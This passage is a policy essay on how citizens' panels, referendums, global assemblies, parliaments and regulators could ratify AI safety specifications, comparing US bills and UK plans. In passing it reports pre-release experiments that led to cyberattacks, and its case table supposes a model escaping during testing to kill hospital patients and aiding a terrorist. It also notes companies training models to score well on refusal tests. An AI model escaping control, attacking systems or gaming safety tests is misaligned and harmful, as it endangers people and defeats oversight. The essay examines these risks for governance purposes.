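The word "deployed" also excludes everything that happens before release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes company experiments in the summer of 2026 that led to cyberattacks on the AI firm Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The companies had not released these models, so the specification would not have applied to them even if the attacks had killed people. The word "directly" creates another gap, because if a terrorist killed people by following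 a model's instructions, the terrorist rather than the model would arguably be the direct cause of the deaths.

This can happen even when drafters act in good faith. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that harm and causation are hard to formalise, so engineers often use a proxy that is easier to measure. A regulator might count how often a model refuses dangerous requests in a test. Once companies train their models to do well on that test, the refusal rate can rise without the danger falling. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

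Ireland's care amendment drifted in plain language, when "shall" became "strive", and anyone who read both versions could see it. Very few people could spot the equivalent change in a page of probabilistic logic. The panel would need a way to check the specification without reading it, perhaps like this:

1. The drafters publish the specification with a plain-language version and a list of its assumptions.
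2. An independent team writes short cases, looking especially for ones where the two texts might disagree.
3. Panel members decide whether the text they approved would allow each case, without knowing how the specification treats it.
4. The drafters correct each mismatch or explain it in public, and parliament settles any dispute.

AI could help with the second step. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find cases where two candidate specifications give different results. The table shows how three cases might go.

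| Case | Text the panel approved | Specification |
|---|---|---|
| A model escapes during testing and shuts down hospital equipment, killing 1,200 people | Forbidden | Not covered, because nobody had deployed the model |
| Fifty systems each carry a risk of just under 1 in 10,000 | Forbidden, if the risks add up | Allowed |
| A model gives a terrorist the missing step for a weapon | Probably forbidden | Possibly allowed, because a person caused the deaths |

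Members would probably need to look at a few dozen cases, which they can do in a weekend if the questions are short. If the texts conflicted in 5% of possible cases, 30 cases drawn at random would include at least one conflict about 79% of the time, and 60 would do so about 95% of the time. A team that searched for conflicts should need fewer. Where members disagree with one another, the public text was probably too vague.

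Nobody appears to have tried this with a safety specification. It would also miss any problem that no one included in a case, and members attached to their text might read it too generously. But it would fit easily into Ostbelgien's procedure, which already brings assembly members back to discuss the politicians' reply. In Ireland, the organisers would have to reconvene the panel before the referendum.

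### Proposals for the whole world

A national limit does little about a system built abroad, and several people have proposed global panels. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern AI* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an early case for choosing citizens by lot. It called for meetings in as many countries as possible, ending in a global citizens' assembly.

By August 2026, Landemore thought there might not be time for that. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes three tiers that run at different speeds:

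- AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and what it should never do. This could produce a draft within months.
- People from around the world then discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
- Local and national citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier texts.

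This is a very large breadth-first design, and its main advantage is that it would still produce a result if the deadline were short. Landemore acknowledges its weaknesses. Chatbot users are not a representative sample of humanity, and the models that summarise their answers are biased towards certain values. She cites a comparison of 25 leading models by The Economist, which found some more secular or individualist than any society on Earth. She would publish regional differences instead of one global average, and wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't control the process.

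The result would have about as much force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce, though governments face some consequences for ignoring it. So the global assembly could "ratify" a text only in a weak sense, unless states agreed beforehand to be bound. The questions Landemore wants to ask also belong to the value layer. Answers such as "AI should never help to kill people" would be a useful start, but someone would still have to choose the threshold.

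In September, *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compared the race between companies and between the United States and China to a stag hunt, in which everyone does best by cooperating but will give up if they expect others to. Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 4 to each player, racing ahead is worth 3, and slowing down while somebody else races is worth 0. A player who thinks the others will all hold back with probability *q* can expect 4*q* from slowing down, which is better than racing only if *q* is above 75%. With two governments and five labs, each player depends on six others. If they act independently, each of the six must be more than 95% likely to hold back.

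This requires a lot of trust, so Landemore and Tang argue that the players need a way to verify each other's conduct and a witness they all believe. In their view, evaluators who work by arrangement with the labs and judge them against the labs' own thresholds can't reassure a rival government. They propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments.

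The argument depends on the stag hunt being the right model. If a government thinks a lead in AI would be worth 5 instead of 3, it will race no matter how much it trusts the others. The assembly would also need technical evaluators to tell it what was happening inside the labs, so it could add independence rather than technical knowledge. The surveys on panels have measured whether citizens trust them, which is almost no evidence of whether the Chinese or US government would.

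Connected by Data's *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* offers a wider choice of five options:

- citizens examine what AI summits and scientific reports have concluded
- a stand-alone global assembly discusses AI
- many separate discussions take place in different parts of the world
- software gathers and combines the views of large numbers of people
- organisers of other citizens' panels add AI to their topics

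The review of summits is closest to Oregon's model, because citizens would examine a text that others wrote. Adding AI to an existing process is probably the easiest option, since somebody has already paid for the organisation and, in a place like Ostbelgien, settled who must reply. None of the five options would give a requirement legal force by itself.

Holding a global assembly too early is also risky. *World citizen assembly about AI* imagines a world assembly on the climate in the early 1970s that treated air pollution as urgent and climate change as a distant problem. Politicians might still be quoting its conclusions today. The same post predicts that most countries' assemblies would not discuss AI safety unless someone raised it. Both problems seem manageable if the organisers give every conclusion an expiry date and put catastrophic risk on the agenda.

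A more modest idea is to use panels before and after AI incidents, but not during them. When a model behaves dangerously, specialists have to find the cause within hours or days, often using information that would be risky to share widely. A panel is badly suited to that job, but it could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, and review afterwards whether they stayed within those limits.

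Under the mass-casualty limit, for example, experts might revise a system's estimated risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. Officials would shut it down at once under powers that a panel had helped to define. Months later, another panel could ask why the original estimate was so wrong and whether the shutdown was justified. This division of work fits the evidence on panels well and avoids asking lay people to approve mathematics. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related role, in which panels would decide whether companies may use people's data, including for training AI.

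### Why not leave it to parliaments and regulators?

Elected politicians already have the authority to ratify safety rules, and voters can remove them if they do it badly. Politicians can also hear secret evidence, bargain over details and amend a law when the technology changes. Most countries set limits for aircraft, medicines and nuclear plants this way, without a panel or a referendum. Lafont's objection that nobody outside a panel can hold its members to account also supports this approach.

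Many AI safety campaigners want government to set or oversee the rules for AI. ARI and the other groups behind the Senate letter asked for mandatory independent audits and for binding standards set by government instead of AI companies. MacCarthy and Beier want policymakers to oversee the development of science-based rules for AI research.

Regulators can keep up with new models better than voters can. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports a bill in the US Congress called the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work". He favours a market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. His objection to frozen rules is a strong argument against holding a referendum on a detailed test, but it doesn't apply to a general limit on risk.

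Legislatures can be slow. *Congress moves at tech pace* praises the FRONTIER Act for going in seven weeks from a discussion draft to a formal bill, introduced on 23 July 2026. But the bill was still not law in early December. In September, Stanciuc (2026) found in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that three other AI proposals in the Senate had no timetable for a vote.

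A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that a rule requiring tests before release can be enforced only to the extent that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, can keep pace with every new model. Private assessors could share the work, but the institute thinks government testing might be faster and more independent because there are so few labs to cover.

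The case for leaving ratification and the specification to these institutions is persuasive. The case for leaving them the value judgement is weaker, because an engineer at a regulator has no special claim to decide whether the public should accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. Politicians have a better claim, but they rarely state an acceptable number of deaths in public. A panel could give them a figure to adopt or reject. It could also give them some political cover, as the Irish assembly did on abortion.

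### Who could ratify a requirement now?

The United States has no national referendum, so a federal limit would have to come from Congress or from a regulator it had empowered. Hashim and colleagues compare three serious bills as of 4 December 2026. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who tests models | Who sets the safety standard | Main limitation |
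|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal standard | Least prescriptive |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Government, through approval before release | No Republican backer |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Government | Most measures start after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the mass-casualty limit, because it would require models to meet government standards. It would also let CAISI set bounds on how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. The Act's 18-month delay is as long as the Irish process took from the panel's first weekend on abortion to the referendum, so a panel could do its work in that time without adding to the delay. Congress would only need to require the regulator to consult a panel before setting the standard and to explain any departure from its advice.

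None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state that allows ballot initiatives could set a stricter limit by popular vote, with an Oregon-style panel to examine the text. The White House can move faster than Congress or a state ballot. According to Hashim and colleagues, it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. No law requires this, though, so a later president could drop the demand.

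Britain's parliament could also legislate, but Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government wants an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law. The government hopes to reach this agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

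These are value judgements and rules of procedure, and they set no threshold for acceptable risk. The AI Security Institute is due to publish more detailed international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. National governments would have to approve the final text, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the support of both the United States and China.

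The prime minister, Andy Burnham, says that "elected governments serving the public" must shape the future of AI. A panel that reported to those governments would be consistent with that, and there is time for one. If Britain convened a panel in January 2027 and it took as long as Ireland's did on abortion, its members would vote in June, with half of the presidency left. Belgium's panel on AI reported when the country's presidency of the EU Council was nearly over.
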